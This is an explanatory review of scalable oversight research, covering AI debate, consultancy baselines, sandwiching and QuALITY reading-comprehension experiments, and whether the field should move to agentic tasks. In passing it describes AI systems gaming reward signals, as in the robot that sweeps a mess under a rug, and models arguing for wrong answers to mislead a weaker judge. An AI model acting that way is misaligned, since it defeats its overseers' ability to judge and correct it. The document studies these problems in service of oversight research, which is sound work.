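# Should scalable oversight research move from question answering to agentic tasks?

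## Scalable oversight, debate, and the two kinds of task

Scalable oversight is the study of how people, or weaker AI systems standing in for them, can accurately judge and train AI systems more capable than themselves. Developers train language models largely on judgments. A person or a second model rates an output, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. The ratings help only as far as the rater can tell good work from bad. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with medical advice. GPT-3 was trained on a lot of text about symptoms and remedies and could probably have given better advice than strangers on a forum, but by default its replies read like those of a random internet user. Raters who lack the medical information GPT-3 learned in training cannot easily tell whether its advice is the best it could give, so they cannot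 easily reward it for giving its best advice.

Most scalable oversight experiments have used questions with known answers. Stronger models argue before a judge, the judge picks an answer, and researchers check it against the known one. The strongest AI systems now work as agents, taking long sequences of actions with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. It is an open question whether oversight experiments should move to agentic tasks too.

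### An office robot

Scalable oversight research began with agents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) posed the problem using a robot that cleans an office. The robot's designers would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so the designers rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot can score well on that signal by sweeping the mess under the rug. The robot should also throw away stray candy wrappers and set aside stray cellphones. The designers can check this by asking the office workers whether they have lost anything, but they can ask only occasionally.

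The experiments that Amodei and colleagues proposed were about agents too. In one, a program would learn to balance a pole on a cart while seeing its reward on only a random tenth of its attempts. A harder version used Atari games. They also gave a reason to worry more about systems that act than about systems that advise, which is that a system that controls an industrial process can do harm that people cannot correct, while one that only makes recommendations has limited means of doing harm.

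The supervisor in the robot example is competent but short of time. Later work took up a harder problem, in which the supervisor could not judge the result even with hours to spare, and "scalable oversight" now usually refers to this problem. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) called for supervision that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance, including when a model has knowledge its supervisors lack or is trying to mislead them.

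### The debate game

The best-known proposal for such a supervisor is debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) defined it for "a question or proposed action". The simplest form of the game works as follows.

1. Two AI agents see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
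4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won, under an instruction such as to favour the agent that said the most useful true thing.
5. One agent's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each to raise its own chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues worked through the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge leans towards Bali, which sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind. At no point does the judge survey everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the month. The judge follows one line of argument, and the hope is that two strong opponents will have steered it to the point on which the matter turns. All of this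 rests on an assumption that Irving and colleagues stated openly and regarded as an empirical matter: that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. (Obfuscated arguments, long false arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate, are the best-known threat to it.)

The theoretical appeal of debate comes from an analogy with complexity theory. If both agents play perfectly and the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the size of the question, a judge limited to polynomial-time checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The same judge checking a single agent's answer can settle only problems in the smaller class NP. Irving and colleagues did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) goes further and argues that an account of scalable oversight has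 to centre on learning.

Irving and colleagues gave debate about a "proposed action" one short paragraph and left the extension to future work. When a system acts on an environment, it can work out each action only after taking the one before, so training needs one debate per action. An agent that takes 300 actions to finish a task would need 300 debates. A model trained to predict the human verdict could judge most of them, which would save human time.

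"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate on a question-answering task, in which a judge had to identify a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset. Two agents saw the image, but the judge, a small neural network, did not. One agent argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Each committed to its digit, and then they took turns revealing single pixels to the judge. They could choose pixels to mislead but could not falsify them. The judge named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time when shown six random pixels, while the honest agent won on 88.9 percent of images when the debaters picked the six. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 percent. The test was strict, because the liar was credited with an image if any of the nine false digits would have won. Without the commitment, when the liar could win with any wrong digit the judge chose, the honest agent's share fell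 to 74.4 percent with six pixels and 59.7 percent with four.

Irving and colleagues explained that they hid the image because debate is meant for systems that reason better than their judge, and few such systems existed in 2018. They instead used systems that had more information than the judge. That substitution has shaped much of the later work. An experiment has an information gap when the AI systems have evidence that the judge lacks. It has a capability gap when they all have the same evidence but the judge is less able to work out the answer. The early language experiments mostly kept the information gap, letting debaters quote from a story that the judge could not read.

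### Consultancy and the other baselines

A high score for judges in debate means little without a comparison. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, sets out the usual comparisons. Every item is a question with two possible answers, and the dataset includes a label, called the ground truth, saying which is correct. The label is fixed before the experiment and does not depend on anything said during it. The researchers score the judge by how often the verdict matches the label. The judge may be a person or, more cheaply, a model weaker than the ones arguing.

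The simplest baseline is direct question answering, in which the judge answers alone. A protocol that cannot beat it adds nothing. In consultancy, a baseline Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023, a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it before deciding. In the standard version, the researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time to imitate the worst case, in which a supervisor's feedback does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues conceded that this probably makes consultancy easy to beat. In open consultancy, the system instead defends the answer it chose for itself. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) prefer open consultancy as a baseline because it lacks an opponent but does not handicap the consultant by forcing it to argue for something it would not endorse.

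*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that when someone reads a model's answer, asks a follow-up and decides whether to rely on it, the exchange already has the structure of consultancy. Comparing debate with open consultancy is therefore close to comparing debate with ordinary use.

### Sandwiching

Sandwiching is a way to test oversight protocols, such as debate and consultancy, before AI systems surpass all human experts. Cotra proposed choosing a task where a model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another, then looking for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the judgments of the more capable one. For example, people who cannot program might try to supervise a coding model as well as software engineers would, or people who know only English might try to supervise a model that translates English into French.

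Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, turned the proposal into an experimental design. Non-experts work with the model, using whatever technique is under test, until they are convinced that it performs the task well. Experts can't help them and only grade the result at the end. The design includes this restriction because nobody will be available to grade a system that surpasses every expert, so a good technique has to work the first time, without correction.

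Their own trial relaxed the design in two ways. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts, which limited the trial to tasks that had one, such as multiple-choice questions. The use of an answer key is a large part of why oversight experiments look as they do. It made them cheap and quick to score, but it ruled out any task for which nobody had already written down the right result.

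The trial used two sets of questions. MMLU consists of exam questions from high school to professional level. QuALITY tests comprehension of stories about 5,000 words long. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, which was not enough to read the whole story. The assistant was a chat model with 52 billion parameters, small and weak by present standards. Accuracy, in percent, was as follows.

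| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, plain prompt | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

Bowman and colleagues found, as they had hoped, that people working with an unreliable assistant scored higher than the assistant did alone and higher than they did without it. The result comes from eight participants, who each answered 100 questions with help and another 100 without. The researchers dropped two others, one from each group, who did so well unaided that the model had little to offer. Participants learned the correct answer after every question, which no supervisor of a superhuman system will be able to do. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. When the group's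 vote reached the highest possible confidence, it was wrong about one time in five on MMLU and one in eight on QuALITY.

Bowman and colleagues listed these weaknesses and another that bears directly on the choice of task. Multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so the model had in effect been trained to answer them, but oversight will matter most when people ask a model to do something unlike its training.

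### What "agentic" adds

A question answering task ends in a single answer that someone can mark right or wrong. In an agentic task, an AI system takes many actions with tools and changes the state of its environment. The agent's trajectory is the full record of what it observed and did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent may say at the end that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database holds a reservation. Someone judging the agent therefore has to consider both the trajectory and the outcome, and the agent's closing statement may be wrong about either.

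The distinction between question answering and agentic tasks is separate from the distinction between fuzzy tasks and other tasks. Cotra called a task fuzzy when no simple program or fixed signal can measure how well a system has done it. Many agentic tasks are not fuzzy, because a program can look up the reservation or run a test suite on the agent's code. A request to design an experiment is fuzzy even if the model replies in a single message. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) names fuzzy tasks as an important next step for debate, arguing that oversight is most valuable there. This is not a recommendation to move to agentic tasks, since an experimenter could take either step without the other.

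A judge overseeing an agent can still answer a yes-or-no question, such as "Did the agent do what the user wanted?" One of the sample questions in Irving and colleagues' definition of debate was whether to interview a particular job applicant, which is a decision about what to do. Moving to agentic tasks changes the material the judge has to examine and how anyone else finds out whether the verdict was right.

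### Three proposals

The proposal that oversight research should move to agentic tasks may mean that researchers should stop running question answering experiments and work on agents instead. The argument for replacement starts from what AI systems now do. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) lists autonomous software engineering and novel mathematical research among the tasks developers train them for, and observes that as tasks broaden, it becomes harder to write automatic rewards that capture everything relevant. If an oversight method's success on exam questions predicts little about its success on such work, then more experiments with exam questions are wasted effort. But replacement would leave researchers without known correct answers, or at least make those answers much harder to get. An experiment that can't establish whether its judge was right is of little use, however realistic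 the task. Elasky and colleagues chose single-turn tasks in 2026, when capable agents were already available, because correctness is easiest to measure there.

A more modest proposal is to add agentic experiments and keep the question-answering ones. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, considers debate alongside two other approaches to oversight and concludes that the evidence is too thin to rank them for agents in production, partly because open-ended agent work often lacks labels for its individal steps. Some researchers already design oversight methods for agents. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), for example, offers a method for overseeing sequences of actions during deployment without an explicit debate. Under this proposal, researchers would still use question answering to test whether a judge can recognise the truth under adversarial pressure, and would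 use agentic experiments to test whether that ability holds over a long trajectory. The drawback is a divided budget, with agentic experiments likely to take the larger share.

The remaining proposal is to move in stages, which is close to what the researchers who designed the question answering experiments intended. Bowman and colleagues expected to remove their two relaxations as it became clear which techniques showed promise. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on a joint research programme at New York University and Anthropic, Bowman (2023) described training judges extensively in domains where someone can check the answers and then trying them in domains "significantly harder and more alien". Bowman also argued for starting with factual questions even if agents are the main worry, because many of the worst scenarios involving deceptive agents require the agent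 to convince people of something untrue, and reliable methods for finding the truth would make that harder.

Unlike the other proposals, staging needs a rule for when to advance and a ranking of methods that holds from one stage to the next. Without the rule, the first stage can go on indefinitely. If debate beats consultancy on exam questions but loses to it on trajectories, the early stage will have selected the wrong method. Bowman called transfer between domains "a big open question".

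## Why experiments used reading comprehension, and what they found

Most early experiments on debate had people or language models argue about short stories from the *QuALITY* dataset. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) at New York University built it to test whether language models could understand documents far longer than the few hundred words most models could then process. The dataset already contained most of what researchers needed to test debate.

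### How the experiment works

In the standard version, two debaters can read a story several thousand words long, usually science fiction. They get a question about it with one right answer and one wrong answer, and each debater defends one. The judge sees only the debaters' arguments and the passages they quote from the story. Software confirms which quotations match the text. The judge then picks an answer, and the researchers compare it with the answer key.

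Hiding the story from the judge creates an information gap that researchers can control. The debaters don't need to be more capable than the judge, because even a very capable judge cannot know what happens in an unread story, and general knowledge is little help with fiction. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues asked judges to estimate the chance that each answer was correct before the arguments began. In 91 percent of debates, the judge put each answer between 45 and 55 percent.

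The dataset came with an answer key that oversight researchers could reuse for free. Pang and colleagues hired 22 writers, who read whole stories and wrote ten four-option questions about each. Three or five other readers then answered each question with no time limit. The majority answer became the label, and the researchers dropped questions that most readers found ambiguous or unanswerable. They kept 6,737 questions, at a cost of $9.10 each. The labels are good but imperfect. When Michael and colleagues asked their debaters to rate the official answers, the debaters called about 10 percent of them arguable and 3 percent wrong.

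Pang and colleagues also had five people try each question with only 45 seconds to skim or search the story. Questions that most of them got wrong went into a subset called HARD, which makes up half the dataset. Debate experiments mostly draw on this subset, since a question anyone can answer with a keyword search doesn't need a debate.

The untimed readers also marked the most tempting wrong option. Debate researchers usually keep that option and the correct one and discard the other two, so a judge who guesses will be right half the time, and 50 percent serves as the baseline. People who had read the story agreed with the key on 93.5 percent of all questions and 89.1 percent of the HARD ones. A judge who reached 89 percent on the HARD questions without reading the story would have matched the experts, which is the aim of sandwiching.

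*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) points out that without the quotation checker, a debater arguing for the wrong answer could make up a different plot in which that answer was right, and the judge would have no way to find out.

In a talk called *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study, said that stories were used partly because repeatable tests of sandwiching are hard to devise, and someone who has not read a story is a convenient stand-in for a non-expert. Stories also help because judges must not know the answer beforehand. People who judge many questions on one subject gradually become experts in it, but a new story makes them non-experts again.

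Khan and colleagues also chose reading comprehension because debate had not worked when they tried it without hidden information. When GPT-4 judged debates between GPT-4 debaters on ten benchmarks, it did worse on nine of them than a model answering alone. Claude 2, a weaker model, gained nothing from judging GPT-4 debaters on tasks such as MMLU. Models told to defend a wrong answer on such benchmarks also tended to concede, which raises the judge's score without showing that debate works. A long story, by contrast, gives the dishonest debater plenty of misleading passages to quote. These are sensible reasons for developing a protocol on reading comprehension, but they mean that Khan and colleagues picked the task partly because debate worked on it, so their success there is weak evidence that debate works elsewhere.

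### When judges could skim the story

The first two experiments on QuALITY found no benefit from debate. In both, the judge could open the story but had limited time to read it.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, were interested in questions that people cannot readily check. Some require expert knowledge, and others have answers that anyone could find given enough time with a long text. They used the second kind as a case study. Fourteen professional writers each defended assigned answers in up to 500 characters, supported by one to three snippets from the story. Each time a judge in a pilot group chose an answer that a writer had defended, the writer earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, since wrong answers are harder to defend.

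In Parrish and colleagues' main experiment, 194 online workers judged the answers, with 90 seconds to look at the story. They rotated through three conditions: the story alone, the story with both sides' snippets, and the story with both sides' snippets and arguments. On about half the questions, the wrong option had tempted both hurried and careful readers. Accuracy on those questions was 68.0 percent with the story alone, 73.3 percent with snippets, and 71.7 percent with snippets and arguments. The conditions ranked in the same order on the remaining questions, so the snippets helped but the arguments added nothing. Of the 91 workers surveyed, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after being misled.

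One possible explanation was that the two writers never responded to each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore hired ten writers to rebut the existing arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). The 16 judges were the better half of a pilot group of 32. They had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain. Judges who saw only the story and snippets were right 74.8 percent of the time. Those who also read arguments were right 72.8 percent of the time, and 72.2 percent after the rebuttals. In a second version, abstaining was the better choice unless a judge was at least 75 percent sure. The share of wrong answers was then almost the same without arguments (13.7 percent) and with them (13.3 percent). None of these differences was statistically significant. With so few judges, the experiment could have missed a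 small benefit, but its results don't suggest there was one.

### When judges could not see the story

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story at all. They wanted the best debaters they could get, as a proxy for future AI systems, so they recruited 12 members of the New York University debate team. The 19 participants, who also included six researchers and a master's student, served as both debaters and judges. The judge could question the debaters and decided when to stop.

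The researchers compared debate with standard consultancy, in which the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time. A consultant could write and quote twice as much per round as a debater, so the judge received the same amount of material in both protocols. Judges chose the right answer in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies. Michael and colleagues estimated that the highest achievable score was about 92.5 percent because of flaws in the answer key.

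Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds to consultancies' 4.0. To discourage judges from extracting the whole story bit by bit, the researchers scored them by the formula log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who declared the answers equally likely and stopped at once would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. By this measure, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, the average consultancy was worse than no conversation.

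Judges also made different mistakes in debate and consultancy. In 52 percent of the consultancies they got wrong, they had failed to get a key piece of evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46 percent of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had failed to present evidence that would have helped. Michael and colleagues hoped that more skilled debaters would make the second kind of mistake rarer, and expected more skilled consultants to make the first kind more common. These percentages come from only about 25 wrong verdicts in each condition. The main comparison is also fragile. Its p-value of 0.04 was calculated as if the sessions were independent, although they shared stories and participants. In addition, the researchers added consultancy only in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates.

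Another 163 sessions used GPT-4 as the debater or consultant, with human judges. Debate had no advantage in these sessions, with judges reaching 78 percent accuracy compared with 80 percent for consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new evidence per round as people did. It was also poor at persuading judges of wrong answers, as they were right more often when its answer was wrong (87 percent) than when it was right (74 percent).

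A few months later, Khan and colleagues obtained a positive result with model debaters. Their main debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model that had not read the story picked the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, and the researchers capped transcripts at 900 words in both debate and consultancy. In the final test, 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. Accuracy, in percent, was as follows.

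| What the judge saw | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48 | 60 |
| Consultancy | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |
| Full story | 92.5 | 89 (published estimate) |

Human judges could also tell fairly well when they were unsure. They were at least 75 percent confident on 65 percent of the questions, and their verdicts on those questions were 94 percent accurate.

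Khan and colleagues then tested how the judge's accuracy changes as debaters become more persuasive, which matters more for future systems than any single accuracy score. They ran a tournament among 20 versions of four models and rated each version by how often it persuaded the judge. The judge was more accurate with more persuasive debaters, because they improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. With consultants, greater persuasiveness made the judge less accurate. Since persuasiveness can be measured without an answer key, the debate result suggested that training models to win debates might make verdicts more accurate even when nobody knows the right answer.

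Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tried such training in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their debater was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, small enough to train cheaply. After learning from existing transcripts, it debated copies of itself. At each turn it wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued from each. The judge's confidence at the end determined which speech counted as better, and training made speeches like that one more likely. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts, because the original model agreed with consultants 72 percent of the time.

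Training the debater raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points on 433 test questions, although the debater's reward did not depend on the answer key. A consultant trained in the same way became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate. The debater learned to quote nearly twice as many words from the story. The consultant seemed to quote less, and almost everything it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

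The most informative part of the study is a set of protocols between consultancy and debate. Accuracy was 68 percent with a single assigned consultant. It rose to 72 percent when the judge assessed a consultant for each side separately and the researchers averaged the results, and to 75 percent when the judge read both consultants' speeches together. Debate, in which each side could reply to the other, reached 77 percent. Seven of the nine points therefore came from seeing both sides, with no exchange between them. One-turn debates, which left no room for rebuttal, also produced verdicts as accurate as those from two-turn debates. Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that rebuttals affected the verdict, although Irving and colleagues had expected debate to work because debaters would expose each other's lies.

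### Why the results changed

Michael and colleagues suggested three reasons why they found a benefit and Parrish and colleagues did not. In their own experiment, debates could go on as long as the judge wanted, so debaters always had to worry about a reply. Judges could also ask questions, and they could not open the story, so they had to rely on the debaters.

Later results count against the first two reasons, at least for model debaters. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions, and that extra rounds did not help model judges. Arnesen and colleagues found no benefit from a second turn. People may make better use of a long exchange than those models did. In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' study, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply. Still, the explanation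 that best fits all the studies is that the story was hidden from the judges.

The experiments also used different baselines, which probably matters as much. Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears one side. In the two-turn experiment, judges without arguments still saw the snippets that writers for both sides had chosen, so they already had much of what a debate provides. On this reading, well-chosen evidence from both sides helps a judge, but it is hard to show that arguments add much, so the positive and null results are compatible.

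The change in results for model debaters is harder to explain. Michael told Quanta Magazine that Khan's team had made the models good enough at debating for a benefit to begin to show. Choosing the best of 16 arguments presumably helped, but debate also beat consultancy in the team's first trial with human judges, which used GPT-4 without that selection. Better prompts may explain part of the difference, and Michael and colleagues had acknowledged that they might not have optimised theirs enough.

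### The trouble with assigned consultants

The positive results mostly show that debate beats consultancy, so they depend on consultancy being a fair comparison. Because the consultant argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time, a judge's accuracy is the average of how often the judge believes honest consultants and how often the judge rejects dishonest ones. A judge who always believes the consultant scores 50 percent. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4-Turbo scored 54 percent as a judge of consultancy and agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90 percent of the time. Much of debate's 22-point lead with that judge therefore reflects the judge's gullibility, which makes the 10-point lead with human judges more informative.

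In *Open consultancy* (2024), Roger argued that researchers should use the open version as their baseline instead. Training would reward the expert for convincing the judge, and the answer it chose to defend would be the final answer. If true answers are easier to defend, even a deceptive expert will learn to choose them.

Roger also argued that open consultancy could sometimes beat debate. The case for the truth might be slightly more convincing on average, while the judge's reactions are so erratic that any one debate is close to a coin toss. A consultant that cannot predict those reactions would then do best by always arguing for the side that is more convincing on average, which is the truth. Roger estimated a 70 percent chance that a trained open consultant would beat both debate and assigned consultancy on QuALITY.

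One of the researchers behind the consultancy experiments replied that they had never intended anyone to use assigned consultancy in practice. They assigned answers to make scores comparable. If a model is already right 90 percent of the time, a judge can score 90 percent just by agreeing with it, without supervising anything. Starting from even odds makes it easier to see how much information a protocol gives the judge. The researcher added that open consultancy should be compared with a form of debate in which the model also chooses its answer. Roger accepted that assigned consultancy was useful for finding out whether debate works, rather than for finding the best way to use an untrusted expert.

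Khan objected to the argument itself. A non-expert may find a lone expert equally convincing whether it argues that the square root of 3 is rational or irrational. In a debate the judge has to choose between the two arguments, and Khan thought debate helps mainly because of this comparison. Khan added that when a lie is more convincing than the truth, an open consultant that wants to deceive can do so every time, whereas an assigned one must defend the truth on half the questions. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better with very capable systems but thought that only experiments could show when the difference begins to matter.

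The even split is justified for the question the researchers were asking. Their experiments show that adding an opponent helps a judge who has no reason to trust the expert. But people normally use an AI system that chooses which answer to give, and these comparisons do not show that debate would help them more than that system already does.

### Finding evidence or weighing arguments

Another objection is that the judge needed someone to find the right passage and hardly needed a debate. *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark for models that read long texts, reuses 202 QuALITY questions and reports that most of QuALITY's questions can be solved by extracting paragraphs. Pang and colleagues had designed the 45-second test to exclude questions that a quick search could answer, and their readers thought that 81 percent of HARD questions needed at least a long paragraph or two of context. But they thought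 only 26 percent needed a third of the story or more.

Khan and colleagues' own data support the objection. In one test, debaters submitted quotations alone, arguments alone, or both. The model judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy because it helped the debater with the wrong answer. The researchers kept the arguments in their main experiments because they were more natural for human readers and closer to how people use language models. Of the 16 human judges who filled in a feedback form, 81 percent said they based their decisions mostly on the quotations.

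The results are still not trivial, because judges reached 88 percent accuracy even though each debater was trying to find passages that would mislead them. Michael and colleagues' human debates revealed only 3.5 percent of the story on average, which they considered promising for questions whose evidence is too long for any judge to read. An agent's trajectory can be that long, so a protocol that reliably brings out the few decisive lines would be useful for overseeing agents.

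Checking those lines would take more than matching quotations against a fixed text. Michael and colleagues expected debaters to need an interpreter to run code when debating computer programs, and links to web sources when debating open-ended questions. Khan and colleagues, who relied on the quotation checker, said their results apply only where debaters can show the judge verified evidence.

The experiments also don't test the case where the judge has all the evidence but can't work out what it means. Michael et al. and Khan et al. both listed this as a limitation, and Kenton et al. called the judge in such experiments "artificially" limited. Elasky et al. point out that debate's advantage on QuALITY weakens when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that part of the gain came from retrieving evidence. Later studies gave the judge the same material as the debaters.

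## What happens when the judge can see everything

In a second group of experiments, the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer but is less capable than the debaters. The judge might get a graduate-level chemistry question with two candidate answers, or a programming problem with a finished program. The debaters have no private text to quote, so they can only point out what the judge could in principle have worked out alone. This is closer to overseeing an agent, since a supervisor can often see the full record of an agent's actions but may not be able to follow it.

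Debate is also harder to justify when the judge can see everything, because a judge who has read the problem may solve it without help. Debate then has to beat a much higher baseline than it does when the judge has not read the story and can only guess at the answer.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues ran the first large comparison. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself each served as judge. They took 128 questions from each of nine tasks, limited each question to two possible answers, and made about 5 million model calls.

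Three of the nine tasks kept an information gap: QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles), and a version of the science exam GPQA in which debaters could quote an expert's explanation. Five "closed" tasks had no hidden text: MMLU, ordinary GPQA, school mathematics, TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions), and PrOntoQA (artificial logic puzzles). The ninth task used college-level questions with images, which the judge could also see.

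Debate beat assigned consultancy on both the hidden-text and the closed tasks. On the hidden-text tasks, debate also beat direct answering for every judge except Gemma 7B, although all four judges did best when they read the article themselves. On the closed tasks, whether debate beat direct answering depended on the judge.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, closed tasks |
|---|---|
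| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues suggested that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and that Gemini Pro 1.5 had no capability gap to close because it was judging itself. They considered the two judges in between the most informative, and concluded that debate helped slightly or not at all. Even the slight benefit is uncertain, because a p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence when it comes from one of many comparisons.

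The researchers also read 12 PrOntoQA debates in which Gemini Pro 1.5 had given the wrong verdict. These puzzles state facts such as "Fae is a cat" and ask what follows from them. In 11 of the 12, the judge had made a logical error. Often the losing debater had already identified the flaw in the other side's argument, as Irving and colleagues hoped debaters would, but the judge had failed to use the objection.

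Judges were no more accurate when debates ran for three rounds instead of one, or when debaters submitted the best of four attempts. Reasoning step by step before the verdict either made no difference or made judges less accurate. More persuasive debaters raised accuracy a little on the hidden-text tasks, but there was no clear trend on the closed tasks, where nothing was hidden from the judge. Khan and colleagues' encouraging result on persuasiveness may therefore not extend far beyond reading comprehension. Kenton and colleagues suspected that models lack practice at judging debates because developers train them mostly to answer questions, and that some training in judging would help.

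### When the expert picks its own answer

Kenton and colleagues also compared open consultancy with open debate. They reused their transcripts, keeping the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini Pro 1.5 would have given by itself. In open debate, one debater defended that answer and the other had to oppose it. Gemini's answer was right on 88 percent of hidden-text questions, 84 percent of closed questions and 71 percent of image questions.

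Judges found the open consultant about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones. These effects roughly cancelled out for the strongest judge on the closed and image questions. Open consultancy gave higher accuracy overall on the hidden-text tasks, and for weaker judges on the closed questions.

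Much of that accuracy comes from the consultant, since a judge who always agrees with it will be right as often as the consultant is. Always agreeing may be acceptable for someone who just wants an answer, but it is useless for training because it rewards right and wrong answers equally. The case for debate in these experiments therefore depends on catching errors.

### Adding a critic

Elasky and colleagues designed their 2026 experiment around this use. A proposer writes a solution to a problem, and a critic, the same model in a different role, states whether it agrees. Both then give two rounds of speeches, and a weaker judge marks the solution correct or incorrect. The baseline is open consultancy, with the same proposer but no critic.

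The critic's instructions describe a collaborative review, in which both participants win if the solution is right and the critic agrees with it. This is very different from the zero-sum game Irving and colleagues proposed. Elasky and colleagues describe their critic as closer to a verifier than to an advocate.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+, graded by hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In an ARC puzzle, the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid, and the output must match the correct grid exactly. The researchers see these tasks as a testing ground for work that is harder to check, such as research plans and long agentic tasks.

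Finding reliable answer keys was hard even for code. In an earlier experiment on the BigCodeBench benchmark, judges accepted 90 percent of wrong solutions after a debate, compared with 30 percent when they saw the solution alone. Elasky and colleagues traced this to the benchmark, where an automated review flagged problems in 646 of 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series of dates including both ends, but its test required one day fewer. Both debaters wrote programs that followed the instructions, and the judge accepted them, but the programs failed the test. The researchers also gave up on mathematics problems graded by their final answer, because models often reached the right number through invalid steps.

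They scored judges by macro-F1, because a judge who always says yes can still get high accuracy. An F1 score combines the fraction of answers a judge puts in a category that belong there with the fraction of answers in that category that the judge finds. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. If three quarters of the answers are correct, a judge who accepts everything is 75 percent accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 43 out of 100. In the results below, the first two number columns show the percentage of problems each model solved alone.

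| Debater / judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Macro-F1 gain over consultancy, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 60.5 | 28.8 | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | 62.5 | 12.5 | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7 | 65.2 | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7 | 59.0 | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
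| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate helped clearly in three pairings and had no detectable effect in the other two, where the experiment could have missed a gain of up to about 3 to 5 points. Where debate helped, it was mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. With the Gemini models, the share of all verdicts that accepted a wrong answer fell from 18.3 to 8.3 percent, and with the larger Qwen models it fell from 16.0 to 8.7 percent. Judges rarely rejected right answers in either protocol. Accepting fewer wrong answers is the more useful improvement for training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

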